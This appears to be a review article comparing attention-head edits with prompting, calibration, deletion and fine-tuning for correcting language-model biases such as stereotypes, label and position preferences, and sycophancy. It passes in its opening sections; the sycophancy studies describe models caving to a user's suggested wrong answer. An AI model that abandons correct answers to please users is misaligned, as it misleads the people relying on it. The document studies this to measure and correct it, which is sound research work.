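# Attention-head edits versus prompting, calibration and fine-tuning for correcting language model biases

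## Model biases, attention heads and the simple corrections they compete with

A bias in a language model is a systematic shift in its answers caused by something that should not matter, such as a person's name, the position of an answer option or an opinion the user has voiced. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies which internal parts of a neural network produce which behaviour, have traced several of these biases to small components, especially attention heads, and edited them. Users of language models also have simpler remedies, such as rewording the prompt, adjusting the output probabilities, shuffling the answer options or training the model a little further. An internal edit may work and still be a worse choice than these remedies, so they need to be compared directly.

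A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then switch to a wrong option, B, when the question is repeated with the user's remark "I think the answer is B". *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) calls this switch caving. The caving rate is the percentage of questions answered correctly without the remark on which the model switches when it is added. It ranged from 4% to 98% across the chat models and kinds of hint tested.

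Someone who wants to restore the right answer could start by adding an instruction to the prompt. *SWAY* (2026), a study of sycophancy, uses one that includes the line "Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." A program could also delete the user's remark before the model answers. A developer with training access could fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples, here ones in which the user's remark and the right answer disagree. An interpretability researcher could change a few attention heads. Gupta and colleagues took the eight heads with the most influence on the switch and replaced their outputs with those the same heads produce when the remark is absent. This is informative as a diagnosis but pointless as a remedy, because it requires running the model on the prompt without the remark, and anyone who has that prompt can simply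 use the model's answer to it. A usable head edit has to work without that second run.

### The biases in question

Social stereotypes associate a group of people with a trait or occupation, as in "women are emotional" (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2023, *Bias A-head?*). Label and position preferences are less charged but distort many tests. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that favours the label "positive" over "negative" whatever the text, the label of the last example in the prompt (recency bias), and option A in multiple-choice questions (selection bias). Judging bias is a similar fault in a model that grades or compares other texts, such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

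In these comparisons, sycophancy means giving up a correct answer because the user doubts it or suggests another. Models can also make unequal decisions about people, changing a recommendation about a job applicant, a student or a patient based on the person's name or sex when nothing relevant has changed. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a male-associated internal representation into a model's processing of a patient's case. The pronouns in the text changed, and the model's answer on the risk of depression changed from yes to no.

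Deciding what "should not matter" is a judgement, and sometimes a difficult one. Sex is relevant to some diagnoses, and a user's guess is sometimes right. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023), a model answered more questions correctly when the user suggested the correct answer than when the user suggested nothing. A correction that makes the model ignore users' suggestions removes this help along with the harm, which is one form of over-correction. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both sycophancy and its opposite, stubbornness, where the model keeps its old answer even though new information in the prompt warrants a different one.

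### What an attention head does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to the vector. The running sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added is called the residual stream. In LLaMA-7B, an openly available model used in several of the experiments, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

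Most layers in such models have two blocks. The feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. The attention block moves information between tokens through parallel units called attention heads. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in total. In the case above, the model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, and the letter B from the user's remark can influence that position only if some head carries information there.

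Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the calculation in a form that makes single heads visible. For every earlier token $j$, head $h$ multiplies the stream vector $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V^h$. It then takes a weighted average of the results, with weights $A^h_{ij}$ that state how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$. Finally it multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O^h$. The whole attention block at position $i$ comes to

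$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)_i=\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\,r_i^{h},\qquad r_i^{h}=\sum_{j}A^{h}_{ij}\,W_V^{h}x_j .$$

The weights come from the match between a "query" vector at position $i$ and a "key" vector at position $j$. The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. Textbooks usually describe the block as stacking all the $r_i^h$ into one tall vector and multiplying it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues obtained the sum by splitting that matrix into one piece per head.

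A head can be removed without retraining because an attention layer sums its heads' contributions. If each term in the sum has a multiplier $m_h$, the model runs as before when every $m_h$ is 1. Setting one multiplier to 0 removes that head's contribution and leaves those of the other heads in the same layer unchanged.

This simple addition holds only within a layer, however. Later layers respond nonlinearly to the altered stream, and the model also rescales the stream before each layer, a step called normalisation that Elhage and colleagues left out of their equations. For these reasons, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does not assume that scores for single heads add up to the effect of changing them together. Backup heads cause another problem, because they contribute little until a researcher disables the head that normally performs their function. Heimersheim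 and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite work in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A head can therefore look less important in a removal test than it is in normal operation.

### Ways of finding a head

One method computes a bias score from the multiplier $m_h$. Yang and colleagues start with a number $L$ that measures stereotyping: how much closer one set of words (say, "emotional") lies to feminine than to masculine words in the model's internal vectors, compared with a second set of words stereotyped the other way. The score of a head is the derivative

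$$b_h=\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h}.$$

A positive score suggests that scaling down the head would lower the measured stereotyping. Scoring all the heads takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model. But the score is a derivative, so it describes the effect of a small change and may not predict what happens when the head is removed entirely.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the output of one head. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, fed LLaMA-7B questions with true or false answers attached and trained one probe per head to tell the two apart. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. High accuracy shows that the head's output contains the information, but not that the model uses it when it answers, as Zhang and colleagues stress in their survey.

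Researchers can also translate a head's output into words. After its last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Zhou and colleagues apply the same matrix to the output of a single head to score the answer labels. They treat a head as biased if its output affects the labels' scores, favours some labels over others, and barely varies between test questions with different right answers. The last condition matters most, because a head that pushes towards "positive" for every film review is not responding to the review. The translation is only approximate in the earlier layers, where the vectors may not yet be in the format that the unembedding matrix requires.

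Activation patching tests causes more directly. For the remark about option B, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the question without the remark and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the question with the remark, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one.
3. Check whether the answer returns from B to the correct option.
4. Repeat for the other heads, then patch the most effective ones together on new questions.

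Heimersheim and Nanda point out that copying clean outputs into the run with the remark shows which heads are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the opposite direction shows which are necessary to maintain it. If two heads each suffice to carry the remark's influence, patching in one clean output may change nothing, because the other head still carries it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of corrupting the prompt and of scoring the output can also lead to different conclusions about the same model.

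None of these methods relies on simply looking at where a head attends. Early work often treated attention weights as explanations, but *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) rejects this practice in favour of intervention. Gupta and colleagues caution that a head may attend to the letter B because the model is already about to choose B, in which case the attention is an effect of the choice rather than its cause.

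### Ways of editing the model

An internal edit is any correction that changes activations or selected components while the model runs, or permanently alters those components. The bluntest is head ablation, also known as masking or pruning, which sets a head's output to zero. A somewhat gentler version replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for the rest of the network. Multiplying the output by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the head without removing it.

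A different kind of edit leaves the heads in place and rescales their attention to chosen tokens. Suppose the user's remark receives a share $s$ of a head's attention. He and colleagues multiply the weights on the remark by a factor $\lambda$ and rescale all weights so that they again add up to one. The new share is

$$s'=\frac{\lambda s}{1+(\lambda-1)s}.$$

With $s=0.4$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the remark's share falls from 40% to about 6%. The method requires knowing which tokens make up the remark, and He and colleagues identify them with an extra call in which the model quotes the passages that put pressure on it. A program with this information could also delete the passages, so deletion is the natural baseline for this edit.

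Steering adds a vector to the activations, $z \leftarrow z+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Usually, $v$ is the mean activation over prompts that show the wanted behaviour minus the mean over prompts that show the unwanted one. Li and colleagues apply this method to the heads with the best probe scores, scale the vector by how much the activations normally vary along it, and choose $\alpha$ by trial. Researchers can also remove the activation's component along $v$ or, as in affine concept editing, set it to a chosen reference value.

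Editing an attention head is more similar to fine-tuning than the names suggest. Adding a constant vector $\alpha\theta$ to a head's result adds the constant $\alpha W_O^h\theta$ to the residual stream, regardless of what the head computes. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compare this with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a weight matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. In its simplest form, LoRA on the attention output also adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, except that the multiple depends on the input instead of being constant.

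### The rival corrections and the access they need

| Correction | How it works | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or worked examples | The prompt asks the model to ignore the irrelevant feature, or shows it solved cases | Text only |
| Deletion or rewriting | A program, or the model itself in a first call, strips the feature from the prompt | Text only |
| Reordering and averaging | The user runs the same question with the options in several orders and combines the answers | Text only, at the price of more calls |
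| Calibration | The user estimates the model's prior preference for each label and rescales the output probabilities accordingly | Output probabilities |
| Fine-tuning | A developer trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour | A tuning service, or full weights |
| Internal edit | A researcher removes, rescales or steers selected heads, layers or directions | Full weights, or at least control over activations during the run |

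Black-box corrections use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they suit users of commercial models who have no access to the weights. Calibration is a borderline case because it rescales the model's output probabilities, which a text-only service doesn't provide.

Prompting also varies more than a single table row implies. *SWAY* found that its plain instruction was unreliable and increased sycophancy in some models. *Beacon* (2025) first identifies how a given model fails and then writes a preamble against that failure. For instance, it tells a model that is swayed by emotional appeals to "ignore all user sentiment and focus solely on logical coherence". A head edit that outperforms a plain instruction may not outperform a preamble tailored to the model.

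Any comparison of corrections for sycophancy should include deleting the user's opinion from the prompt. Weston and Sukhbaatar had LLaMA-2-70B-chat rewrite each prompt without the opinion and then answer the rewritten version, which brought accuracy to 80.3%, against 82.0% on prompts that had never contained an opinion. The second figure indicates roughly how much accuracy any correction could recover by ignoring the opinion. They also tested leaving the prompt as it was and adding a request for an unopinionated answer.

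Fine-tuning is a simple baseline in that it requires no theory of where the bias sits. It is not strictly black-box, because it changes the model's weights even when a customer of a tuning service only uploads examples and never sees the weights. A developer who tunes a model directly needs the same weight files as a researcher who edits heads, so when full weights are available, access alone does not settle the choice between fine-tuning and head edits.

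### A cause and a best remedy are different claims

Studies of biased heads tend to conflate the causal claim that a head produces a bias with the practical claim that editing that head is the best correction. The practical claim can be false even when the causal claim is true.

To test the causal claim, a researcher changes the head's output on new prompts, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares the result with a random control, the same edit at randomly chosen heads. Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test in three models. Editing their eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switches on new questions, pooled over four kinds of hint, while editing random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. Even with such a result, the heads may only pass on a signal that other components produce. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the general point that a component's importance in activation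 patching does not establish that its own weights implement the behaviour.

Testing the practical claim that editing attention heads is a useful way to correct a bias requires comparing the edit with a decent instruction, deletion, calibration or fine-tuning on the same questions, and measuring what each method damages. Patching experiments cannot replace this comparison.

The best-known warning against using location to guide edits comes from work on facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the model GPT-J completes correctly, such as which country Paris is in. They located each fact by disturbing the subject's name with random noise, restoring the model's internal vectors around one layer at a time, and measuring how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They edited the facts with ROME, which makes a small change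 to one feed-forward matrix. Edits did not succeed best in the layers where restoration had the largest effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between restoration effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location results raised this to 94.8%.

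These results concern facts in feed-forward layers, and biases in attention heads may behave differently. The relationship between locating and editing also varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which examines models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, finds a correlation of 0.98 between the two in one model and only 0.33 in another. Researchers therefore have to try several places to find out where to edit.

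Wang and Veitch asked whether a successful edit shows that the researcher found the right heads. They repeated the truthfulness experiment of Li and colleagues on Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, using 16 heads selected by probes. With the original steering vectors, these heads clearly outperformed random ones. Wang and Veitch then replaced the steering vectors with ones trained to make truthful answers more likely and false ones less likely, and the same random heads did about as well as the selected heads. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were each as effective alone as the selected heads, and none of the five had a high probe score.

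This result covers one behaviour in one fairly small model, and the selected heads kept a slight lead on the multiple-choice test. But it weakens the usual random control, because the control's outcome can depend on how good the edit is. It also bears on the practical claim, because the strongest edit in the experiment was a restricted form of fine-tuning, and confining it to the selected heads produced answers about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning the attention output in every layer.

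## Removing attention heads to reduce social stereotypes

Researchers who remove attention heads to reduce stereotyping can compare the result with the unedited model, the same model with random heads removed, the same model with heads chosen by another method removed, or a correction that doesn't remove heads. Only the last comparison helps show whether removing heads works better than other kinds of correction, and few studies of social stereotypes include it.

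### Random heads as the rival

Yang and colleagues did most of their masking on BERT-base, an early transformer that fills in missing words and has 144 attention heads. They ranked the heads by the derivative score described above and masked the top three. They used the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which underlies that score, to measure gender stereotyping before and after masking. A SEAT score of zero means no stereotyped association. To check whether masking harmed the model's predictions, they tracked pseudo-perplexity, which rises as BERT gets worse at guessing hidden words.

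| Heads masked in BERT-base | SEAT (lower is less stereotyped) | Pseudo-perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| Three with the highest bias scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| Three with the most negative scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| Three at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Masking three heads lowered the stereotype score by about 10% with almost no loss of fluency. Also masking the other 42 positively scored heads brought no further reduction and left pseudo-perplexity 40% above its starting value. This is unsurprising, because the heads' scores describe only the effects of small changes. Masking random heads reduced fluency about as much as the targeted masks did and made the stereotyping slightly worse, so the choice of heads clearly mattered in this model.

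Yang and colleagues used SEAT both to select the heads and to measure the effect of masking them, which makes the result partly circular. They therefore repeated the masking with a second measure, which compares how readily BERT fills a blank with "she" or "he" in sentences about careers, mathematics and science. With the top 15 heads masked, the association of women with the arts rather than mathematics fell from 1.23 to 0.71. But the association of women with family rather than careers started at 1.39, never fell below 1.23, and rose to 1.57 when all 45 heads were masked. This second test had no random control.

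They also checked what the heads respond to. They took 500 sentences from a Reddit forum, each containing a gendered word and an associated stereotype, and swapped the gendered word for its counterpart, so that "women are emotional" became "men are emotional". After the swap, attention from the stereotyped word to the gendered word dropped significantly in the positively scored heads but not in the others. This supports the labelling of the heads, though the test measured attention patterns rather than the model's answers.

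Yang and colleagues did not test the masked model against the usual alternatives, including two whole-model corrections they describe: equalising attention across all heads, and counterfactual data augmentation, which trains the model on gender-neutral text. They did apply their head scores to four models that other researchers had debiased by training or prompting, and found fewer strongly biased heads than in the originals, though some remained. In three of the four, some heads that had counteracted stereotyping now added to it. They read this as a hint that such methods may cover up stereotypes instead of removing them. This is weak evidence against those methods, because head scores don't measure the model's output, which is what affects users.

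The paper's figures for a larger model incidentally favour ordinary training. LLaMA-2 (7B) had a SEAT score of 0.27, and its chat version, which Meta had tuned on human feedback, scored 0.18. That is a drop of a third, compared with a tenth from masking three heads in BERT. The models differ too much for a fair comparison, but the result suggests that one might find fine-tuning more effective than masking heads.

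A stricter random control uses heads from the same layers as the located ones, because removing a late head may change the output more than removing an early one, whatever either encodes. A 2026 audit used this control on the vision heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In the audit, ablation lowered the measured gender association only from 0.381 to 0.362, or about 5%. *Locate then Correct*, a different study of CLIP, reports a much larger benefit on image sets with misleading backgrounds or gender imbalances. Its method improved accuracy for the worst-served group by more than 50% compared with other corrections that need no training. But the method also boosts features from heads that help with the task, so the gain can't be attributed to removal alone.

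### Better ways of choosing which heads to remove

BERT only fills in blanks. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, turned to six models that write text, from DistilGPT-2 with 88 million parameters to Llama 2 with 7 billion. They fed each model sentences that mention different social groups and had a classifier rate the toxicity of the continuation. If $t_s(x)$ is the toxicity for prompt $x$ when it mentions group $s$, and $\bar t(x)$ is the average over all groups, then

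$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{s}\left|\,\bar t(x)-t_s(x)\,\right| .$$

Suppose a model continues a sentence introducing a trans father with text that has a toxicity of 0.6, and the same sentence about a gay father with text that has a toxicity of 0.8. The average is 0.7 and each score is 0.1 away from it, so the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A model that is equally toxic about everyone has a bias of zero on this measure.

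Zayed and colleagues removed each attention head on its own and measured the change in bias and in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. They kept the heads that mattered most for perplexity, usually the top 30%, and from the rest, removed those that increased bias the most. Gender bias fell by 8% in Llama 2 and by 19% to 39.5% in the other five models.

All five rival methods in this study also remove heads, choosing them by weight size, by gradient size, at random, by bias score alone or by perplexity score alone. Removing heads by bias score alone often gave the lowest bias but damaged the model's language too much, and the other rivals did not reduce bias consistently. Protecting important heads is therefore an improvement over earlier pruning. The experiment did not compare this approach with an instruction, a toxicity filter or fine-tuning.

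Zayed and colleagues also examined whether the same heads contribute to different biases. In GPT-2, one head worsened all five biases they measured (gender, race, religion, nationality and sexual orientation) and another worsened four. Removing heads chosen for their effect on gender bias usually lowered the other biases too, although religious bias rose slightly in DistilGPT-2. An instruction about gender might also reduce other biases, but nobody has measured this in this setting.

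As they acknowledge, their method scores heads one at a time even though the separate effects do not add up. Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, address this by searching through combinations. Llama 2 has 1,024 heads and therefore $2^{1024}$ possible subsets, and testing a single subset takes about 13 minutes on one graphics processor. They proceeded as follows:

1. Remove random sets of heads, about 27,500 of them in the case of Llama 2, and record the bias and perplexity each time.
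2. Train two small neural networks to predict these numbers from the list of removed heads.
3. Search with the small networks in place of the language model, adding or dropping one head at a time.
4. Remove the best set from the real model and measure the actual bias and perplexity.

The third step uses simulated annealing to search for a subset. It accepts every change that lowers a weighted sum of predicted bias and perplexity, and accepts a change that raises the sum by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls over time, so the search becomes less likely to accept changes that raise the sum. The small networks evaluate about 2,940 subsets per second on an ordinary processor. However, collecting the training data and fitting the networks took roughly 1,900 GPU hours for one model, which is a lot of computation for a method meant to avoid retraining.

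The table gives the results for four of the six models, with perplexity in brackets. For random removal, Dasu and colleagues took out up to 20% of the heads and kept the best result.

| Model | Unpruned | Attention Pruning | Fairness-aware pruning | Best random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.402 (43.6) | 0.255 (52.1) | 0.270 (58.1) | 0.292 (56.3) |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 (35.6) | 0.241 (41.9) | 0.221 (47.2) | 0.168 (54 million) |
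| GPT-J | 0.446 (11.7) | 0.264 (13.2) | 0.288 (13.2) | 0.379 (14.6) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.400 (6.8) | 0.316 (7.2) | 0.342 (6.8) | 0.377 (9.5) |

The claim of up to 40% less gender bias is based on GPT-J, whose bias score fell from 0.446 without pruning to 0.264 with the method. Fairness-aware pruning achieved a 35% reduction on the same model, so the search added about five percentage points. Dasu and colleagues write in the abstract that the method outperforms "state-of-the-art bias mitigation strategies", but they compared it only with fairness-aware pruning, random pruning, and pruning by weight size or gradient size. They discuss changes to the training data, fine-tuning and output filters as related work but did not test them.

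In GPT-2, the best random removal of heads cut bias by 27%, compared with 33% for fairness-aware pruning and 37% for the search, and it harmed perplexity slightly less than fairness-aware pruning did. Much of the bias reduction in GPT-2 therefore came from removing heads at all, regardless of which ones. The gap between random and targeted removal was much wider in GPT-J and Llama 2, so the choice of heads accounted for most of the reduction in those models.

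The results for GPT-Neo 125M show why a bias score means little without a fluency score. Random removal produced the lowest bias of any method, 0.168, but the model's perplexity was 54 million and it could no longer write coherent text. Dasu and colleagues point out that meaningless text has a low bias by default, because it is no more toxic about one group than about another. Smaller losses of fluency, such as the perplexity increases of 13% in GPT-J and 19% in GPT-2 under the search, might also lower the score, though by less.

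These models continue text and have had little or no training in following instructions, so a fairness instruction would probably be a weak comparison, and its absence is understandable. However, a comparison with output filtering would have been easy to add. The researchers already had a toxicity classifier, which they could have used to select the least toxic of several continuations from the intact model. This method needs no access to the heads and leaves the model's perplexity unchanged, though it multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

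Other researchers have tried less drastic edits than removing whole heads. *Toward Inclusive Language Models* (Hossain, Raj and colleagues, 2025) uses soft pruning, which weakens components instead of deleting them. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) proposes ROBIN, which removes a small subspace from a head. A head in LLaMA-7B produces 128 numbers for each token. If the stereotype occupies only a few directions in that space, an edit can delete those directions and leave the rest of the head's output intact. This should cause less collateral damage than ablating the whole head. It also makes the edit more like steering, where the choice of direction matters as much as the choice of head. Jahan contrasts this approach with existing repair methods, which mostly change inputs and outputs or retrain the model. A finer head edit would have to outperform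 those methods to be worth using.

### Rescaled attention against a persona prompt

Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, did include a prompt among their rivals. Their method, ATLAS, weakens attention in selected layers instead of removing heads. It applies to questions that name two people and give no grounds for choosing between them. In one of them, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. The bias ratio $b$ is the probability of the person the model prefers divided by the probability of the other. Over $N$ questions, the score is

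$$\mathrm{EBS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,1-b_i}.$$

Equal probabilities give a score of 1, and a model that always assigns one person twice the probability of the other scores 0.37. Higher scores are better, unlike in the studies above.

For each question, ATLAS first runs the model to find which person the model favors. It picks the three layers in which the last token attends most strongly to that person. Starting with the first of these layers, it multiplies the attention on the favored person by a factor that falls in steps from 1 to 0.01, and stops when the bias ratio no longer improves. It keeps that factor and moves to the next layer. This takes up to 33 trial settings per question.

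The average gain across all test sets was 0.31 for GPT-J, 0.19 for GPT-2 XL, 0.17 for LLaMA 2 and 0.13 for LLaMA 3. Perplexity rose by only 0.34% on average. Adiga and colleagues applied the same procedure to random, middle and bottom-ranked layers in GPT-J, and found that applying it to the selected layers reduced the bias ratio more in every category. Since the other layers received the same tuning, this is good evidence that the choice of layers matters.

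They tested four rivals. One was a persona, a sentence added to the prompt: "You are a judge who embodies fairness, impartiality, and is not biased." Context steering, the second, strengthens the effect of that persona on the output. The other two are internal edits. PASTA shifts the attention of preselected heads towards chosen words, here the name of the less favoured person, and LASER simplifies weight matrices by discarding their smaller components. On GPT-J and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a standard set of such questions, the gains that Adiga and colleagues list for eleven kinds of bias average out as follows:

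| Correction on GPT-J | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| LASER | 0.01 |
| Persona prompt | 0.02 |
| PASTA | 0.20 |
| ATLAS | 0.29 |
| ATLAS with the persona prompt | 0.33 |

The comparison appears to favor the internal edit strongly, but it does not support Adiga and colleagues' general conclusion that prompting is insufficient. GPT-J dates from 2021 and was not trained to follow instructions, so a sentence about fair judges is little more than an odd opening for the text it continues. The LLaMA models would have been a better test, but the persona results cover only GPT-J. The prompt also had a single fixed wording, whereas ATLAS tuned its factors for every question, using the same quantity that the score measures.

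ATLAS needs access to the two probabilities to tune its factors. A program with that access could replace both probabilities with their average, which would give a perfect score of 1 on every question without changing the model. Adiga and colleagues did not include this trivial output correction, which no method could have beaten on their measure.

The measure also excludes "I don't know", which is the best answer when the text gives no evidence either way. The original BBQ allows this answer, but Adiga and colleagues dropped it because a model that writes freely has no fixed list of answers to choose from. Their score therefore rewards an even split between two unfounded guesses and gives no credit to a prompt that makes the model say there is not enough information.

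A well-balanced model may still give unbalanced answers because, when it always outputs its most likely word, a small remaining difference decides the answer. After the edit, GPT-J named the other person in 26% of the questions about religion and in 83% of those about race and social class combined. In many cases, the edit replaced one unfounded answer with the opposite one. On the questions about age, Adiga and colleagues also tried 27 settings in which the model picks its words partly at random. The imbalance between the two answers shrank in 15 and grew in 6. The most useful result may be in the last row of the table, where the persona and the edit together worked better than either did alone.

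### Step-by-step reasoning against masked heads

*Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stronger prompt. They asked eight chat models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. One version of the prompt told the model to answer directly without reasoning, and the other added "Let's think step by step". Another language model judged the replies, counting a refusal or a fair explanation as fair and a choice of one group as unfair.

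Step-by-step reasoning reduced unfair answers in all eight models, by 62% to 92% when the question came in a single message and by 44% to 97% when it was spread over two. The results clearly show that direct answers were less fair, but the abstract and introduction are confusing on this point. The published abstract has direct answering "reduce" unfairness by 391.9% to 534.5%, although a percentage of answers cannot fall by more than 100%, and the introduction assigns the lower average to direct answering.

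Han and colleagues suspected that direct answering relies on a few biased heads that stay quiet when the model reasons. Their method, DiffHeads, collects fair and unfair answers from both kinds of prompt and scores every head by how strongly its output points in the same direction as the tokens of the answer:

$$S_h=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\left[\left(W_O^h z_r^h\right)^{\top}\bar v\right]_+^{2}.$$

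Here $R$ is the set of token positions in the answer, $z_r^h$ is the head's result at position $r$, $W_O^h$ is its output matrix and $\bar v$ is a reference direction taken from the first few tokens of the answer. The bracket with the plus sign sets negative values to zero, so pushing against the answer adds nothing to a head's score. After adjusting for differences between layers, DiffHeads selects heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and sets their output to zero.

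In the headline results, masking attention heads cut unfairness by 49.4% under direct answering and 40.3% under step-by-step reasoning, each compared with the same prompt without masking. A user who wants fairer answers, however, is choosing between masking the heads and simply asking the model to reason. Han and colleagues report the figures for this comparison in their 2025 preprint but do not make it explicit. The table shows the percentage of unfair answers in the two models they edited.

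| Model and format | Direct answer | Direct, random heads masked | Direct, located heads masked | Step-by-step prompt, no masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one message | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one message | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two messages | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, two messages | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 | 5.9 |

The prompt to reason, used alone, reduced unfairness more than masking heads did in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Llama with two messages, masking did better by about eight points. Averaged over the four cases, unfairness fell from 55% to 28% with masking and to 14.5% with the prompt, relative reductions of 49% and 74%. The largest gap was in Qwen with two messages, where more than half of the answers remained unfair with masking, compared with 6% with the prompt.

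Masking also reduced accuracy. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.3% to 82.1%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.8% to 52.1%. Qwen lost about two points on each. Han and colleagues call these losses minimal, but nearly seven points is a large drop on a knowledge test, especially when adding a single sentence to the prompt usually corrects the bias better. Reasoning makes answers longer, which takes more time and money. Someone who needs one-word answers at high volume might still prefer the mask, which added 0.19 seconds per answer in Qwen.

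The strongest evidence for masking heads comes from combining it with step-by-step reasoning. If the 40.3% cut is an average of the same kind, masking lowered unfairness under reasoning from 14.5% to about 9%, below what either correction achieved alone. But this result counts against the explanation behind the method. If the heads were dormant while the model reasons, removing them should make little difference. In a separate test on Qwen, masking the suspect heads changed the unfairness score by up to 60 points under reasoning and by no more than 18 under direct answering, the reverse of what dormancy predicts. The random control shows that the located heads do affect unfair answers, but the account of why reasoning helps remains doubtful.

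The comparison also starts from an unusual baseline, a direct prompt that forbids the model to explain itself. This pushes the model towards naming a group, which the judge then marks as unfair. Han and colleagues did not include a neutral prompt that simply asks the question, so the direct prompt may have created some of the unfairness that masking removes. They also did not test an explicit request to avoid stereotypes or to decline questions that have no fair answer, even though they cite earlier work on such instructions. Such a request would take less computation than step-by-step reasoning, because it allows a short reply, and it would be a direct alternative to the mask in the one setting where the mask has a practical advantage.

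## Head edits against calibration for label, position and judging bias

Label and position biases are easier to correct from outside the model than stereotypes are, because the irrelevant factor is known and easy to vary. A user can swap options A and B, or replace a film review with a blank, and knows how the correct answer should change. If a model picks A both before and after the swap, the letter or the position determined its choice. There is no equally clean test for free text about social groups. Researchers therefore had several output corrections for label and position biases before anyone edited attention heads to remove them, and some of the head-editing studies use those corrections as baselines.

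### Dividing out the model's preference

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use*. The user first runs the prompt with a content-free input, such as "N/A", where the text would normally go. Whatever the model answers, it cannot be responding to a text, so its probabilities estimate its prior preference among the labels. The user then divides the probabilities for each real text by these and rescales the results to add up to one:

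$$\hat p_j(x)=\frac{p_j(x)/p_j(\text{blank})}{\sum_k p_k(x)/p_k(\text{blank})}.$$

Suppose a model gives the blank review 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and gives a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Without calibration, the model labels the real review "positive". Dividing the real review's probabilities by the blank review's gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which rescale to about 0.39 and 0.61. The label changes to "negative" because the real review made "positive" less likely than it was for the blank review.

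With two labels, the procedure is equivalent to moving the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7, so it cannot change which of two reviews the model scores as more positive. It requires one extra model call, and the resulting estimate applies to every text that follows the same instructions and examples. The user has to repeat the call when the examples change.

The blank input may not be neutral. For example, "N/A" could push a model slightly toward a negative label. Domain-context calibration instead uses random words from the task's own texts. Prototypical calibration uses no blank input and groups the model's output probabilities for many real texts into clusters, one for each label.

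### Reordering the options

A user can ask a multiple-choice question with its options in several orders and average each answer's probabilities. Averaging over every order guarantees that the result doesn't depend on the original order. Four options have 24 orders, so 1,000 questions take 24,000 calls. Rotating the options so that each appears once in every position takes 4,000 calls.

PriDe, a method from 2023, gets most of the way with far fewer calls by estimating how much the model likes each letter. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, set out the calculation. PriDe assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's prior for that letter times its belief in the answer printed beside it:

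$$P_{\text{obs}}(d_i\mid I)\;\propto\;P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)\;P_{\text{content}}(o_{I(i)}),$$

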